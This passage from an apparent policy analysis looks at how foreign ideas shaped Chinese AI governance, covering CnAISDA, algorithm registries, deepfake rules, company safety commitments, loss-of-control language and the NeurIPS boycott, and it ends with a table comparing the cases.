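In the same month, China launched a larger project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Geopolitechs had predicted in 2025 that the organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The July meeting suggests that it has not done so entirely, since an organization of governments is a poor place for researchers to compare test methods. But there is little sign that CnAISDA has achieved its original aim of joining the network of institutes.

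### Form or substance

Foreign influence on CnAISDA mostly affected its form. Outsiders helped persuade China to create a body that foreign institutes could recognise, but domestic politics left it without the powers that made the British institute useful. Still, CnAISDA gave China a way to discuss such subjects outside the United Nations, its usual preferred forum.

Singer and colleagues also suggest that Xi's call in April 2025 for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response may reflect the thinking of CnAISDA's experts. The timing fits, since he spoke two months after CnAISDA's launch. But the expert known to have briefed the Politburo that month was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who is not among the CnAISDA leaders listed by AI Frontiers. Someone else may have carried CnAISDA's ideas to Xi, but no public account identifies anyone who did.

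CnAISDA could still influence policy by giving Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen more standing when they advise officials. It would be evidence of this if a test that one of them first proposed at a CnAISDA meeting became binding.

### Algorithms and deepfakes

Some foreign ideas entered China's earlier rules without any advocacy campaign. According to Sheehan, an expert the CAC consulted on its algorithm rules pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. The CAC later created a registry of companies' algorithms. As in New York, its public entries briefly describe what each algorithm does and sometimes the data behind it.

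The idea of an algorithm registry could have reached China from New York, and the two registries are partly alike, but domestic causes explain China's registry at least as well. Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, had called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through a Baidu search advertisement. China already registered websites and many other things, and the CAC had set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019. The registries also differ in purpose, since New York's helps citizens check on their government and China's mainly helps the government check on companies. New York may have given Chinese officials a useful example for a decision they would have made anyway.

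Foreign influence is easier to see in the early debate on deepfakes. Sheehan found that almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited research from the United States. The first, in August 2018, described an American military research project on detecting fake videos. Six months later, a Chinese internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a television clip, and the video went viral. A Beijing newspaper used a video explainer from Carnegie, the think tank where Sheehan works, in its coverage of the scandal.

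In April 2019, two months after the clip appeared, a legislative subcommittee proposed banning the use of technology to fake a person's likeness. It said some ministries had asked for rules on face-swapping. The clip and the public reaction to it are enough to explain why officials acted. American research more plausibly affected how they understood the problem, because Chinese journalists had been reporting on that research before the scandal.

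American scholarship is also distantly connected to the protections for delivery riders. The sociologists behind the *Renwu* article often cited American academics such as Nick Seaver, who studies algorithms as part of culture. But nobody has said that Seaver's work led to the article, and the Chinese researchers could have described dangerous delivery times without it.

### Extreme risks in official documents

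In 2021, before the first foreign AI safety institute existed, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that said AI should always remain under human control, so the 2023 Bletchley summit cannot have introduced the idea. Western books and papers may have, since some Chinese policy advisers were already citing them in 2021.

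AI safety then became much more prominent. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that the way China's AI community discussed it had changed significantly over the previous two years. In May 2023, Chinese scientists joined foreign colleagues in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Several of these scientists had access to officials and could raise such concerns with them.

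Meetings with officials are weak evidence of what the officials learned. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about loss of control, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Less than two months later, TC260 added its principle on preventing loss of control to the Framework. But official summaries of the meeting do not list the risks the two men discussed, and Chen had no known part in the Framework.

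Foreign influence on testing is better documented. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for dangerous abilities in 2025, it used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, could bring British methods into Chinese standards through his work at TC260, but no published standard yet shows that he has.

Chinese scientists may have contributed as much to the official texts as foreign scientists. At WAIC in 2025, Zheng Nanning warned that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Version 3.0 of the Framework raised a very similar concern 14 months later. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the idea is common in writing on AI safety.

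Another possible explanation is that officials drew their own conclusions from the incidents that TC260 cites in version 3.0. Foreign companies and researchers documented many such incidents, so outside evidence probably had an effect even where outside advocacy did not. A foundation might therefore achieve as much by funding a careful public test of AI agents as by funding another meeting.

### A borrowed promise and a boycott

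The commitments Chinese companies made in December 2024 closely follow the Seoul commitments, according to AI Frontiers, but they omit the promise to stop developing a model that is too dangerous. As with CnAISDA, the Chinese version kept mainly the parts of the foreign model that were easy to adopt. The ideas may have come through Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments later. By October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and companies elsewhere had a patchy record.

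Outside action can also reduce cooperation. In March 2026, Chinese scientific societies boycotted the NeurIPS conference over its rule barring some Chinese scholars and accused the organisers of politicising academic exchange, Xinhua reports. About two weeks later, the 16 societies' initiative on AI governance opposed "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles".

The Chinese groups gave the conference's rule as their reason for the boycott. It is harder to tell whether the rule also led to the later initiative, since Chinese officials had complained about "small circles" for years and the societies may have started drafting the initiative before the dispute.

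Foreigners excluded Chinese participants in both the NeurIPS dispute and the CnAISDA case, but with opposite results. China could hope to join the network by creating an institute, whereas a scholar whose employer is on a sanctions list can do nothing to get the employer removed. These two cases suggest, but don't establish, that exclusion is more effective as pressure when China can meet a condition for ending it. Dario Amodei's call for export controls included no such condition.

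### Comparing the cases

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. "Size of change" describes the whole policy, including the parts that domestic causes explain.

| Case | Evidence of outside influence | Size of change | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of CnAISDA | Strong for its existence and timing; weak for its structure | Moderate: a recognised contact point without regulatory power | The Party's 2024 decision to supervise AI safety |
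| Algorithm registry | Weak to moderate: an expert cited New York during consultations | Large: regulators later used it to hold back chatbots | Liu Deliang's proposal and older Chinese registries |
| Deepfake rules | Moderate for how officials understood the problem; weak for the decision to act | Large: binding duties on labelling and consent | Public anger over face-swapping |
| Protections for delivery riders | Weak: Chinese sociologists cited American ones | Moderate: binding but vague duties | Chinese surveys, journalism and public anger |
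| Companies' safety commitments | Strong: close match with the Seoul text | Small: voluntary, with no promise to stop | Chinese rules already required some testing |
| Extreme risks in official documents | Moderate: many carriers, little testimony from drafters | Moderate: mostly non-binding, with a mandatory agent standard in preparation | Chinese scientists' own work and incidents involving AI models |
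| NeurIPS boycott | Strong: Chinese groups named the conference's rule | Small and negative: less scientific contact | Existing anger over American sanctions |
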